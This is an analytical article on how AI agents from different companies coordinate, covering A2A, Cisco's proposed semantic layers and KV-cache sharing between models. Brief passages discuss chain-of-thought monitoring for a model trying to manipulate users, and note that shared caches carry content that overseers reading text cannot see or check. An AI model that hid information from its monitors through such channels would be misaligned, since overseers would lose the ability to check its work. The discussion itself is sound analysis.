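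Fleming and colleagues reach a similar verdict on A2A and MCP, using the example of a request for a flight to "New York" that doesn't name an airport. All of them, including Pandey, work for Cisco, and their paper proposes a new layer in which agents would agree on definitions before starting a task, so they have an interest in finding a gap. But A2A's own supporters disagree about whether that gap has been filled. The Linux Foundation says in *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) that A2A provides "a common semantic model". In the same press release, Luca Muscariello of Cisco calls A2A "the syntactic layer" and says there is still an opportunity to build richer semantics. Muscariello's description fits the specification better. A2A defines what a "task" is and when it counts as completed, but not what "hold a car for Thursday night" commits the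 rental company to do.

### Why agents keep their reasoning private

Support for meaning is missing partly because the work is unfinished, but A2A keeps agents' reasoning private on purpose. One of the guiding principles in its specification is "opaque execution", under which agents work together "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". The trip agent sees the rental agent's card, its messages, the state of the task and the result, but not the model, memory or plan behind them.

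The project's website in 2025 gave two reasons for this, security and the protection of intellectual property. A2A lists memory, tools and "proprietary logic" as things that agents can keep private. In the holiday example, suppose the trip agent's notes show that the customer would pay up to $90 a day for a car. A rental agent that was about to quote $60 would then have a reason to quote more. A full reasoning trace from the rental agent could also reveal the company's secrets to a rival, such as how it sets prices when few cars are left.

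Opacity also lets the rental company change its model or reorganise its software without breaking anyone else's system, as long as other agents depend only on its messages and results. A standard for sharing plans or memory would have to describe every agent's internals, which differ greatly and change often. But opacity also means the trip agent can't tell whether "car available" came from the live booking system or from a guess.

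The principle allows agents to keep their plans private but doesn't require them to. An agent can put its plan in an ordinary text message, and A2A allows extensions that add new kinds of data. But many agents can't send their raw reasoning, because the company that runs the underlying model withholds it from them. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the raw trace. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace for signs of trouble, such as an attempt to manipulate the user.

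Monitoring is a less obvious reason than commercial interest to keep reasoning traces private. OpenAI thought a trace would be most informative if the company did not train it to look acceptable, and it didn't want to show users traces without that training. If traces regularly went to other companies' agents, developers would presumably feel the same pressure to make them look acceptable, and the traces might become less useful for catching a misbehaving model.

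Competitive advantage is easier to understand, because a rival can use traces as training data. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained several smaller models on examples generated with its own reasoning model, R1, and made them much better at mathematics and programming. A company that sent full traces to every agent it dealt with would be giving this material away. Anthropic gave a related reason, preventing misuse, when it began returning summaries of its Claude 4 models' reasoning in 2025.

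Developers sometimes need a model to resume its earlier reasoning, for example after a tool call. Providers can return the reasoning trace in encrypted form for this purpose. The developer's software stores the trace and sends it back with the next request, but only the provider can decrypt it. This works for one agent that keeps using the same provider's models. But a hotel agent couldn't read the trace to find out why the flight agent chose the late flight. The flight agent would have to write an explanation separate from the original trace.

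A team that wants its agents to exchange full traces can avoid the provider's restriction by running a model with downloadable weights, because it can read all of that model's output. The commercial objections are much weaker when one company owns all the agents, as in Anthropic's theorem-proving project. They are strongest between separate companies, such as the airline and the rental firm, whose agents know the least about each other's constraints.

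## How can agents agree on what a task means?

Agents from different companies can work together while keeping their reasoning private if they agree on a goal and find out when it changes. Computer scientists worked out much of what such an agreement involves around 1990. Cisco has since proposed several protocols that would provide parts of this agreement, and has tested some of those parts.

### What a joint goal requires

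*Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) compares ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic coordinate through signs and the rules of the road without being a team, whereas drivers who decide to go somewhere together in a convoy are a team, and the group seems to have goals of its own. The difference matters most when something goes wrong. A driver in traffic can turn off without telling anyone, but if a driver in a convoy does so, the others may wait an hour at the next junction.

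The theory starts with a single agent. According to a summary in lecture slides by Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, an agent has a "persistent goal" to achieve p, relative to a reason q, if p is not yet true and the agent wants it to be. The agent keeps wanting p until p is true, p is impossible, or q no longer holds. In the holiday example, the hotel agent's p might be a room for Thursday night, and q the customer's wish to travel. If the customer calls off the holiday, the agent can drop the goal.

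A joint goal requires more than every member having the same persistent goal and all of them knowing it, because that arrangement would break down as soon as one member learned something the others hadn't. Suppose the airline cancels the only Thursday flight. The flight agent sees that the trip is now impossible and sensibly gives up, but the hotel agent hasn't been told and pays for a non-refundable room.

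*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) defines a joint goal in a way that avoids this problem. A group has a joint persistent goal to achieve p if its members mutually believe that p is not yet true and mutually know that they all want it. They must also mutually believe that each of them will keep a "weak" goal until they all know that p is true, impossible or pointless. A member with a weak goal is either still pursuing p, or has privately concluded that p is true, impossible or pointless and is trying to make this known to the whole group. A joint goal therefore includes a duty to tell the others. The flight agent can stop looking for flights when the airline cancels, but it still has to tell the hotel and car agents.

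A protocol for shared intent has to get agents to agree on the same goal and what would count as achieving it, not just deliver a description of the task. Each agent also needs to learn that the others have accepted the goal, so a broadcast without replies isn't enough. Finally, the agents need a rule that the first one to learn that the goal is met, impossible or pointless must tell the rest. A2A does a little of this by using task states to notify the caller when a task is finished, but the caller's other partners don't find out unless the caller tells them.

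No protocol can fully satisfy the definition. Mutual belief means that everyone believes something, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. Agents can't reach that state by exchanging messages over an unreliable network, because whoever sends the last message never knows whether it arrived, so engineers have to settle for acknowledgements and time limits.

### A flight to New York, message by message

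Fleming and colleagues' proposal is mainly a way to get agents to agree on the same p. It would add two layers, L8 and L9, above the web's existing transport, numbered to follow the seven layers in the standard model of computer networking. L8 covers each message's envelope, a label for its purpose (such as REQUEST, PROPOSE or QUERY) and the expected order of replies. Fleming and colleagues think A2A, MCP and SLIM already provide much of this. L9, the new part, would give agents a "shared context", meaning a formal, versioned definition of the terms and tasks in one field, such as travel.

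Suppose a traveller's agent wants an airline's agent to act on the request "I need a flight to New York for next Tuesday from LAX" (LAX is the main Los Angeles airport). The two agents begin with a handshake. The traveller's agent sends an SL-HELLO message listing the contexts it supports, such as version 2.1 for travel and version 1.0 for supply chains. The airline's agent replies with SL-SELECT, naming the travel context. The traveller's agent then sends SL-LOCK. After that, both agents check the content of every message against the travel context, and they can reuse the locked context in later exchanges.

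The next step is grounding. The travel context defines a "bookFlight" task with three required fields, and the semantic layer tries to fill each one from the request.

| Field | Words in the request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | "from LAX" | LAX |
| Date | "next Tuesday" | 4 November 2025 |
| Destination | "New York" | Ambiguous: JFK, LaGuardia or Newark |

The layer sends a QUERY that names the destination field and the value it couldn't resolve, so the airline's model doesn't have to guess the airport. The traveller's agent replies with an INFORM that gives the airport, such as JFK. The airline's agent starts looking for seats only after this reply. If a request used a term that the context didn't define, the agents would negotiate a meaning and could add it to the context.

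The last step, consensus, is for larger groups. An agent proposes a change, and the proposal spreads until a quorum (a set minimum number of agents) commits to it. Fleming and colleagues describe this step only briefly and did not test it. A quorum is also weaker than a joint goal. For example, if two of three agents are enough to move the holiday to Friday, the third may still have a car reserved for Thursday.

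The flight example shows how much depends on whoever writes the context. Fleming and colleagues complain that a request to "book a ticket to New York" doesn't state the class of service, but their own "bookFlight" has no field for it, so L9 would let through the unwanted business-class ticket in Reid and colleagues' example. Fleming and colleagues also warn that an agent might misread "next Tuesday", yet in their worked example the phrase becomes a date without any clarification. A required field forces the agent to supply a date, but a model still has to judge whether the customer's words were clear.

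The handshake also works only because both agents already support the same version of the same context. Fleming and colleagues don't explain what two agents should do if they have no context in common, which was one of the problems with FIPA-ACL's ontologies. They also leave out the duty to report bad news. An agent could send an INFORM message saying that the flight no longer exists, but no rule requires it to.

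### What the experiment found

Fleming and colleagues tested grounding and clarification on two existing datasets. The first, AmbigNQ, consists of general-knowledge questions, of which 1,172 have several valid readings and 830 have only one. The second, SGD, is a collection of conversations with booking services, from which they took flight requests. Each request involves three free-text details and a choice between eight airlines. The airline is unclear in 57 requests and clear in the other 273.

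They compared three methods on Claude Sonnet and on Gemma, a much weaker model. In "Guess", the model had one call and could not ask questions. In "Clarify", it could first ask a question in ordinary language. The L9 method used one call to mark each field as grounded, ambiguous or missing, then sent a query about each unresolved field. The table gives the percentage of correct results, with the average number of model calls in brackets.

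| Dataset and model | Method | Ambiguous requests | Clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ, Sonnet | Guess | 35% (1.00) | 69% (1.00) |
| | Clarify | 44% (1.10) | 73% (1.01) |
| | L9 | 52% (2.00) | 69% (1.00) |
| AmbigNQ, Gemma | Guess | 25% (1.00) | 50% (1.00) |
| | Clarify | 28% (1.31) | 50% (1.24) |
| | L9 | 38% (2.00) | 50% (1.00) |
| Flights, Sonnet | Guess | 0% (1.00) | 23% (1.00) |
| | Clarify | 67% (2.93) | 33% (1.96) |
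| | L9 | 72% (1.00) | 66% (1.00) |
| Flights, Gemma | Guess | 16% (1.00) | 29% (1.00) |
| | Clarify | 75% (3.00) | 52% (2.07) |
| | L9 | 88% (1.00) | 86% (1.00) |

Fleming and colleagues emphasise that L9 beat guessing by 13 to 72 percentage points on ambiguous requests, where guessing does badly because no model can work out which of eight airlines a customer prefers if the customer hasn't said. Clarify is a fairer comparison, since a developer can get it just by telling an agent that it may ask questions. L9 beat Clarify by 5 to 13 points on these requests, and the 5-point gain amounts to about three flight requests out of 57. On clear general-knowledge questions, Sonnet did slightly better with Clarify than with L9.

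L9 had a bigger advantage on the clear flight requests, where Sonnet was right twice as often with L9 as with Clarify and used half as many calls. A "clear" request settles the airline but may leave out other details, which L9 could also ask about. Some of the reduction in calls probably comes from the design of the test, in which a script answered the queries. A real agent's model would have to read and answer each one.

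Fleming and colleagues also tested whether the shared definitions helped, or whether any chance to ask would have worked as well. They repeated the L9 procedure with Sonnet but removed the list of candidate values, using 300 of the AmbigNQ questions and all the flight requests. Accuracy on the ambiguous questions fell from 51% to 35%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. On ambiguous flight requests it stayed at 72%. They argue convincingly that a model can easily notice that a customer hasn't named an airline, but may not think of every way to read a general-knowledge question.

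The list of candidate readings may have made the AmbigNQ test too easy. With it, the L9 method averaged exactly two calls on ambiguous questions and exactly one on clear ones, so it seems to have asked about every ambiguous question and no clear ones. Without the list, it averaged two calls on both kinds, so it apparently asked every time. The readings presumably came from the dataset's annotations, which also determine which questions count as ambiguous. If so, the model only had to check whether the list had more than one entry. The test still has some practical relevance, since a real travel context would also list New York's airports, but the result applies only where someone has already written down the possible readings.

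Fleming and colleagues removed the candidate values but apparently kept the named fields, so the flight result doesn't show that shared definitions are useless for bookings. The result fits well with Reid and colleagues' simpler idea of a form with named fields.

Fleming and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Their script always answered correctly, while a real partner might misunderstand the question or not know the answer. They ran each condition once, without significance tests, and used a single flight service. They scored answers by matching text and didn't compare the scores with human judgement. They also deliberately left out security, including the risk that someone poisons the shared definitions. Another limit is that no two agents negotiated a context in the experiment, so the handshake remains untested. NeurIPS (2026), a leading AI conference, lists the paper as a poster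 at a workshop on 11 December, so it is still at an early stage of publication.

### What "100,000 users" means

VentureBeat's *AI teams agreed on the wrong answer in 75% of debates* (2026), an article sponsored by Outshift, recounts a business example that Pandey uses to explain why agents need to agree on intent. A sales agent learns that a deal depends on a feature that supports 100,000 users and tells the engineering agents. They build it for 100,000 cumulative users, but the customer meant 100,000 at the same time. Kleinman's *The "silent failures" hiding in AI agent teams* (2026), also sponsored by Outshift, describes the two readings as registered accounts and people online at once.

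If one account holder in twenty is online at the busiest moment, a feature built for 100,000 accounts would handle only 5,000 simultaneous users, a twentieth of what the customer needs. Yet every agent would have completed its task, and every message would have been valid. A shared record of the conversation wouldn't necessarily prevent this. AGNTCY's Agent Connect Protocol has "threads" that, according to Yuan and colleagues, preserve a conversation's state across sessions and agents, but both sides could read the same thread and still understand "users" differently.

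Outshift has released two open-source protocols, ACCORD and CONCORD, that work above A2A and MCP. ACCORD gets agents to agree on intent before they start work, and CONCORD helps them coordinate and negotiate if they diverge later. The names are not acronyms, according to SuperDataScience's podcast page *Connection Is Not Cognition* (2026).

Kleinman writes that ACCORD would flag the word "users" before anyone started building. Flagging it is the hard part, because neither agent has any reason to think it has misunderstood. The request seems closer to Fleming and colleagues' general-knowledge questions than to their flight bookings, since nothing is obviously missing from it. If ACCORD works anything like L9, it will need a list of the possible meanings of "users". A software company could easily write one, because engineers know this ambiguity well. The list would help less with a word whose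 double meaning nobody had noticed.

The agents may agree on the wrong thing. The sales and engineering agents could discuss the word, settle on registered accounts and build the feature they agreed on. To avoid this, the sales agent has to recognise that it doesn't know what the customer meant, and ask.

CONCORD is for agents that understand each other but have different goals. In Pandey's account, the sales agent is meant to bring in revenue quickly, the finance agent protects the profit margin and the legal agent checks the contract, so the deal stalls even though each agent can do its own job. CONCORD is supposed to keep such disagreements visible until the agents reach an outcome each can accept.

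*IoC CFN Cognitive Agents*, the documentation for a package of Internet of Cognition code, gives some idea of how this could work. The package includes a "semantic negotiation agent" for several parties. It uses NegMAS, a framework for negotiating over several issues at once, and a protocol for transferring "semantic state". Mycelium, a project that builds on related code, also uses NegMAS and can connect to Claude Code. In this kind of negotiation, each agent can give way on the issues that matter less to it. Engineering might accept an earlier launch if the first version only has to support 20,000 simultaneous users, and sales might accept the smaller number if the contract sets a date for supporting the rest. This negotiation code is probably close to what CONCORD does, though the two may not be the same.

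A bargain of this kind falls short of a joint goal because each agent keeps its own aim and accepts the deal as serving that aim well enough. If engineering then finds that it can't meet the later date, it may have a reason to keep quiet. Under a joint goal, it would have no such reason. A bargain may be the best that separate companies can do. Inside one company it seems a strange place to start, because the owner of all the agents could give them a common goal and reward them for meeting it.

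It is also unclear how well such tools work when a company adds them to agents it already has. Kleinman says they are designed to work "without a complete rebuild". Stone quotes a 1996 warning from the AI researcher Barbara Grosz that capabilities for teamwork "cannot be patched on". Her warning probably applies less to language models than to the programs she had in mind, because a developer can change what a model reports to its partners by adding a sentence to its instructions. But someone has to measure whether the agents then behave as a team. Kleinman claims that silent failures "can now be measured and fixed", but gives evidence only that the failures happen, not that ACCORD or CONCORD reduces them.

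### Sharing what would change a decision

Agents can also coordinate without first agreeing on a goal, by telling each other how their plans depend on circumstances. *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma et al., 2025), a paper from MIT and Cisco, proposes that agents share their decisions along with "sensitivities", which describe how those decisions would change if something else changed. For example, the flight agent might say that it will book the afternoon flight, but would switch to the late one if the rental desk stayed open until midnight.

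The protocol works in rounds. Each agent receives its neighbours' latest decisions and sensitivities, then makes its own decision and writes its own sensitivity. In the paper's supply-chain example, an agent orders 120 units and adds that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%, or 5 fewer if its supplier's capacity improved. The protocol then combines the neighbours' sensitivities and uses them to adjust a few "coordination variables", such as a target for stock, which guide the agent's next decision. Chopra and colleagues write the adjustment as

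θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · g(t)

where θ is the agent's current set of coordination variables, g is the combined signal from its neighbours and η sets how far the variables move in one round. If the sensitivities are numbers, the protocol can average them. If they are sentences, a language model reads them and works out the adjustment. When the whole group needs a single answer, the protocol takes the median of the agents' values. For proposed ticket prices of $10, $12 and $40, the median is $12, so one extreme proposal can't drag the result upwards as it would with an average.

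Chopra and colleagues tested the protocol in three simulations. They compared agents using it with agents that shared their decisions and free-form reasoning. This comparison is more informative than one with agents that shared only decisions, because it tests whether what-if statements add anything to ordinary reasons.

The first was the Beer Game, an exercise in which a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and manufacturer each see only their own stock and their neighbour's orders. Small changes in demand tend to grow as they pass up the chain, because each company overreacts to the one below it. When customer demand doubled in the fourth round, the agents that shared sensitivities settled within 3 to 4 rounds, while the baseline took more than 10. Total costs fell by 41.8%, from $7,300 to $4,251. Costs were higher, at $4,680, when the agents shared sensitivities as numbers instead of text.

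In another simulation, 20 agents with different budgets and schedules had to agree on a time and price for a cinema trip. Between 70% and 75% agreed when they shared sensitivities, even if each could talk to only some of the others. With the baseline, agreement never rose above 35%. Chopra and colleagues report that the protocol scales to 200 agents, while the baseline stops producing agreement beyond 20.

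The remaining simulation, Fishbanks, gave 12 fishing companies a reason to overfish shared waters. Sensitivities improved the sustainability score by 25.2%, and the agents avoided the 2.5% financial loss that the baseline agents made. Chopra and colleagues call this a "win-win", but the fish population still collapsed, and the protocol kept it above the danger level for only two more seasons. The 25.2% improvement is also below the range of 41% to 100% that the paper's abstract gives for all three simulations.

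It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the sensitivities themselves, because the new protocol also merged them into variables that steered the next round, while the baseline agents only read each other's reasons. The protocol already uses a language model to turn free-form text into adjustments, and the same model could presumably do this with ordinary reasons, although Chopra and colleagues say that nobody can systematically combine free-form reasons in this way. Testing a baseline that tries this would show whether agents need to share what-if statements or only need a summary of the reasons they already give.

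The agents also ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, with three to five trials per setup. Current models are far more capable and might handle the Beer Game well with ordinary reasons alone, so the advantage could be smaller today. Chopra and colleagues assume that the agents cooperate and act synchronously, and they leave false sensitivities for future work.

Sensitivities make a plan easier to predict, but they don't commit an agent to anything. The flight agent could list every condition it can identify that would change its booking and still fail to tell the hotel and car agents when the airline cancels the flight.

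## Can agents share internal states instead of words?

Language models compute with long lists of numbers and produce a word only at the end of each step. Several research groups have built systems in which one model passes some of those numbers directly to another instead of writing a message. This works well between copies of the same model and, with recent methods, fairly well between small models from different developers. It is much less suited to agents from different companies, and some of the reported gains don't come from the information passed.

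### What a word leaves out

To generate each token, a model computes a hidden vector, a list of numbers that depends on all the text so far. It turns the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then uses those probabilities to pick the next token. Suppose the flight agent's model gives "afternoon" a probability of 50% and "late" 45%. If it picks "afternoon", the message doesn't show that "late" was almost as likely.

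Turning a hidden state into a word seems to lose a lot of information, measured in bits. One token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 conveys at most about 17 bits (log₂ 128,000). A hidden vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, almost 3,900 times as many.

The larger figure, though, is how much a vector can hold, not how much useful information it carries. An uncompressed photo of a blank wall takes up as much space as one of a crowd, and many slightly different vectors lead a model to the same next word. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that hidden vectors from Qwen3-8B, which also have 4,096 numbers, can be up to 377 times as efficient as text tokens. This estimate is about a tenth of the raw ratio and depends on an assumption about how models encode meaning.

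A model computes its hidden vectors from the text it receives, so they can't contain any fact about the customer or the flights that wasn't in that text or the model's training. The hotel agent could recompute the vectors by running the same model on the same text. Sharing them saves that work and passes on details that the sender might have left out of a summary.

### The attention cache

For every token a model reads, each of its layers computes two sets of numbers, a key and a value. The key works like the label on a folder and the value like the contents. When the model processes a new token, it compares that token with all the earlier keys and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best. The software keeps the keys and values in memory, called the key-value cache or KV cache, so the model doesn't have to recompute them at every step.

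Once a model has filled its cache, it no longer needs the text. Software can copy the flight agent's cache into a second copy of the same model, which then continues as if it had read everything the flight agent read. A hotel agent that received this cache would have the whole fare comparison, including the checked bag that the flight agent wrongly assumed.

The cache is large. Take a model with 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (parts of the layer that store separate keys and values), 128 numbers per head and two bytes per number. Each token needs both a key and a value, so it takes up

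2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB.

A 1,000-token message is therefore about 131 MB, compared with roughly 4 KB as text. A 450 GB/s link between chips in one server can move that in about 0.3 milliseconds, but a 300 Mbit/s Wi-Fi connection takes 3.5 seconds.

Long documents make the problem worse. In *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack*, Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) used questions that require reading about 120,000 tokens of Wikipedia, and split the text among three agents running Qwen3-8B. That model's cache takes 144 KiB per token, so the three caches total nearly 18 GB. The receiving agent also had to fit all 120,000 positions into its own context, which left too little room to answer any of the questions.

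### Passing the cache between copies of one model

LatentMAS, the system that Zou and colleagues built, needs no training. In its sequential version, four copies of one model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver:

1. The planner reads the question and its instructions, which fills its cache.
2. Instead of picking a token, it takes its latest hidden vector as its next input. A fixed matrix first adjusts the vector to resemble the inputs that the model normally receives.
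3. It repeats this for a set number of steps. Accuracy peaked at around 40 to 80 steps.
4. The software places the planner's cache in front of the critic's own cache, layer by layer.
5. The critic and the refiner go through the same steps, and the solver writes the answer in words.

Zou and colleagues compared LatentMAS with a single model and with the same team exchanging text, using nine benchmarks covering mathematics, science, common sense and programming. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-14B, in the order single model / text team / LatentMAS.

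| Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | Output tokens | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7 / 93.8 / 95.2 | 1,118 / 3,324 / 644 | 536 / 3,729 / 1,952 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 92.6 / 95.9 / 95.6 | 773 / 2,985 / 426 | 338 / 5,125 / 1,136 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 64.7 / 80.3 / 80.7 | 1,746 / 3,444 / 1,841 | 1,360 / 4,142 / 1,420 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 76.8 / 81.1 / 86.5 | 2,366 / 5,934 / 2,042 | 1,084 / 4,062 / 1,285 |

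On average, the sequential version beat the text team's accuracy by 2.8%, used 71% fewer tokens and ran four times as fast. The savings are much more impressive than the accuracy gain, but they are relative to a text team. LatentMAS took longer than a single model in every row of the table, so it removes much but not all of the overhead of using a team.

Rossi and colleagues' method, CacheBack, reduces the amount of cache data agents send. The receiving agent sends its question, and the sender's model finds the positions in its own cache that receive the most attention from the question's words. The sender transmits only those positions, each as a single vector 18 times smaller than its full keys and values.

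With Qwen3-8B and a quarter of the positions, the receiving agent answered 55.3% of the Wikipedia questions correctly, against 40.7% when the other agents wrote reports. The median time fell from 612 seconds to 192. The agents writing reports also knew the question, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But there were only 50 questions, and the gain may come more from selecting positions than from using vectors. Rossi and colleagues point out that the sender could transmit the tokens themselves for positions that come from the source text, which would make the message another 75 times smaller. An agent might get some of the same benefit by quoting relevant passages instead of summarising them.

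### Translating between different models

Models from different developers can't read each other's caches. The models split text into different tokens and have different numbers of layers and heads. Even where the sizes match, training gives the cached values different meanings. Researchers get around this by training a translator that converts one model's cache into a form the other can use.

In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) have one model, the Sharer, help another, the Receiver. Both models read the same question. The software matches their tokens and layers, then a small network combines their caches and adds the result to the Receiver's cache. Each layer has a gate that can switch the addition off where it doesn't help. Fu and colleagues trained only the small network, on 500,000 general examples, and left both models unchanged.

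The main tests of Cache-to-Cache used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, as the Receiver. Across four multiple-choice benchmarks and three Sharers, Cache-to-Cache was 3 to 5 percentage points more accurate than having the Sharer write an analysis. On one benchmark it cut the time per question from 1.6 seconds to 0.45, mainly because the Sharer no longer had to write 80 tokens.

However, most of the improvement didn't require a different model. The Receiver averaged 37.0% by itself and 41.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. It reached 46.4% with a second copy of itself as the Sharer and 48.0% with a different model as the Sharer. The other model's distinct knowledge therefore seems to account for less than 2 of the 11 points gained.

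Later work has made translation more accurate. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, found that accuracy depends on which layers receive the translated cache. An error in an early layer passes through all the later ones, and an error in a late layer leaves few layers to correct it. They trained several translators, with a router that chooses among them for each token, and added a training penalty for departing from what the receiving model would have computed itself. In tests with small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, the receiving models kept 95% of the accuracy they had when they read the text themselves.

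*Swarm Telepathy* (Alabdulkareem, Tenison and colleagues, 2026) went further by translating caches between model families without the receiving model processing the document. The sender reads a document, and a translator predicts the cache the receiver would have built from it. A second method compresses this cache to about as many positions as a written summary has tokens. The receiver then gets the compressed cache and a question. The table shows average scores over seven question-answering datasets and five summary lengths.

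| Sender → receiver | Score with written summary | Score with translated cache | Sender's computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B → Llama 3 8B | 42.9 | 57.8 | 8.8 s → 2.2 s |
| Llama 3 8B → Qwen3-14B | 42.9 | 61.9 | 6.2 s → 2.4 s |
| Gemma 3 12B → Qwen3-4B | 38.0 | 56.2 | 19.8 s → 2.9 s |

These are large gains, but the test favours the cache in two ways. First, the sender writes its summary without knowing the question, so it may leave out the fact that matters. For the first pair, the cache's lead shrank from 18.9 points to 10.7 as the summaries grew from about 117 tokens to 656. Second, the budgets are "matched" by positions, not bytes. A cache of 113 positions for Llama 3 8B takes up about 15 MB, while a 117-token summary takes up about half a kilobyte. Not knowing the question probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since written reports also did worse in Rossi and colleagues'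 test, where the agents did know the question.

### Extracting shared features

In *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) have agents share far less than a whole cache. They treat the agents' hidden vectors as mixtures of underlying features, which they call "thoughts", and try to separate the features several agents have in common from those only one has. In their example, two agents recommend ways to get to an airport. One chooses a car for speed and luggage, and the other chooses a train for speed and punctuality, so speed is the shared feature.

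After each round of discussion, the software collects the hidden vector from the end of each agent's answer. A trained network compresses these vectors into features and estimates which agents each feature influences. The software then weights the features relevant to each agent by how many agents share them, and places them in front of that agent's next input as one or more extra vectors. The agents still exchange written messages.

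Zheng and colleagues tested teams of three agents on two sets of math problems. On the harder set, Qwen3-1.7B scored 93.0% with their method, 75.8% with a method that fine-tunes the agents for debate, and 43.6% with a single answer. With Llama 3 8B, their method led by 6 points on the harder set but fell slightly behind on the easier one. They also prove that the features can be recovered under certain mathematical conditions, but it is hard to know whether real models meet those conditions. Their main experiments don't test whether features from a different problem would have helped just as much.

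### Whether the content matters

Two other teams have run that kind of test on LatentMAS. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) replaced the cache an agent should have received with one from a different question. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on school mathematics was 93.68% with either cache. Zou and colleagues had reported a gain of 2.8 points over text. In all seven of their tests of Qwen3 models on standard benchmarks, Cheng and colleagues could rule out an advantage that large for the right cache.

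The right cache mattered a great deal when the receiver lacked information. Cheng and colleagues gave the sender four made-up word pairs, then asked the receiver for the partner of one word. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache about irrelevant pairs, it got about a quarter right, the same as guessing among four options.

Cache-to-Cache failed the same test, scoring about 23% with the right cache. This may be partly because Fu and colleagues trained it on text that both models had read, whereas the test requires it to pass on facts that only the Sharer has seen. Still, the result fits their finding that a second copy of the Receiver provides most of the benefit.

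*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) found both effects. On competition mathematics, LatentMAS raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 points compared with sending no message. About 8 of those points remained when the message came from a different mathematics problem, perhaps because it still steered the model towards a useful style of working, as a worked example does. The split is rough because the test used only 60 problems and one run.

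Sharing caches therefore seems most worthwhile when agents have different information. This supports Pandey's argument about scattered knowledge, but such agents often belong to different organisations, and caches are hardest to share between organisations.

### Different companies, changing models

The first obstacle is that all these methods need access to a model's internal states, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge may be unavailable for closed models. A provider that withholds its model's written reasoning is unlikely to share the model's cache.

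The number of translators also grows quickly. Alabdulkareem and colleagues' method needs one for each direction between each pair of models, or n(n − 1) for n models. Twenty models would need 380. Each takes less than a day to train on one graphics processor, so a company could train enough for a handful of models, but an open network probably couldn't. A common intermediate format would reduce the number to 2n, or 40 for twenty models, but when Lee and colleagues tried an existing method of this kind on their three model families, it scored zero in several tests.

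Internal states also transfer poorly between versions of the same model family. Alabdulkareem and colleagues tested an earlier translation method, designed for models within one family. It averaged 73.5% from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-8B but only 47.3% from Qwen3-4B to the older Qwen2 7B. Some of that drop may reflect a weaker receiver, though their own method fell only from 72.3% to 68.1%. Pandey's cognition fabric would be especially vulnerable to this problem because it is meant to store latent states as well as text. A company that replaced its model would have to translate its stored caches or rebuild them from the original text, but its written notes would still work.

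Sharing a cache can also reveal too much. A trip-planning agent's full cache would include everything the agent had read, including the customer's $90-a-day limit for a car. A receiver with a model that can use the cache can ask that model questions, which is how Cheng and colleagues recovered the private word pairs. Fu and colleagues suggest that cache sharing could improve privacy because it involves no explicit text, but that seems wrong when the receiver has such a model.

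Checking a cache when it arrives is even harder. Ordinary software can search a written message for suspicious instructions or compare a landing time with the airline's schedule. It can't run these checks on a cache's keys and values, and the receiving model may not detect a problem either. When Cheng and colleagues supplied the wrong word pairs, about 64% of the answers matched those pairs.

Sending the original text alongside the cache would help people follow the exchange, but it wouldn't show everything the cache contains. Alabdulkareem and colleagues had Gemma 3 4B write short captions for pictures, and Llama 3 8B, which can't process images, answer questions about the pictures. Llama got 13.3% right from the written captions and 39.6% from the translated cache of the same captions. The cache carried details of the pictures that the captions left out, so someone checking only the captions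 would have missed them.

### How the methods fit Cisco's plan

None of these systems implements Pandey's protocols, but they show what the latent and compressed classes might involve.

| Method | What the receiver gets | What the agents need | Closest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | The whole cache | The same model | Latent |
| Cache-to-Cache | A translated cache, merged with its own | A translator, and the same text | Latent |
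| Swarm Telepathy | A translated and shortened cache | A translator with access to the text | Between latent and compressed |
| CacheBack | One vector for each selected position | The same model | Compressed |
| Thought Communication | A few vectors of extracted features | A network trained on the agents' hidden vectors | Compressed |

Pandey intends the latent class mainly for local clusters, and the evidence supports that choice. In a local cluster, one operator can run the same model everywhere, update all the copies together and move caches over fast links.

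Size may not be the main difficulty for the compressed class, which is meant for slower connections. A 15 MB cache takes about 0.4 seconds to cross a 300 Mbit/s connection, and in Alabdulkareem and colleagues' test with the shortest summaries, skipping the summary saved the sender about 2 seconds. But compression doesn't give the airline and the hotel chain compatible models or help either company check what the other has sent.

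## Do agents that share their reasoning do better work?

Teams of agents that share what they find beat a single agent on some tasks, mostly hard ones that split into separate parts. They do worse on tasks where each step depends on the one before. It is hard to say how much of the gain comes from sharing, because a team usually also gets more computation than the single agent.

### Three reasons a team might win

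Suppose one agent answers a difficult research question correctly 40% of the time, and a team of three gets it right 60% of the time. The simplest explanation is that the team made three attempts. If the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78% of the time, so a team that could recognise a correct answer would reach 78% without its members communicating.

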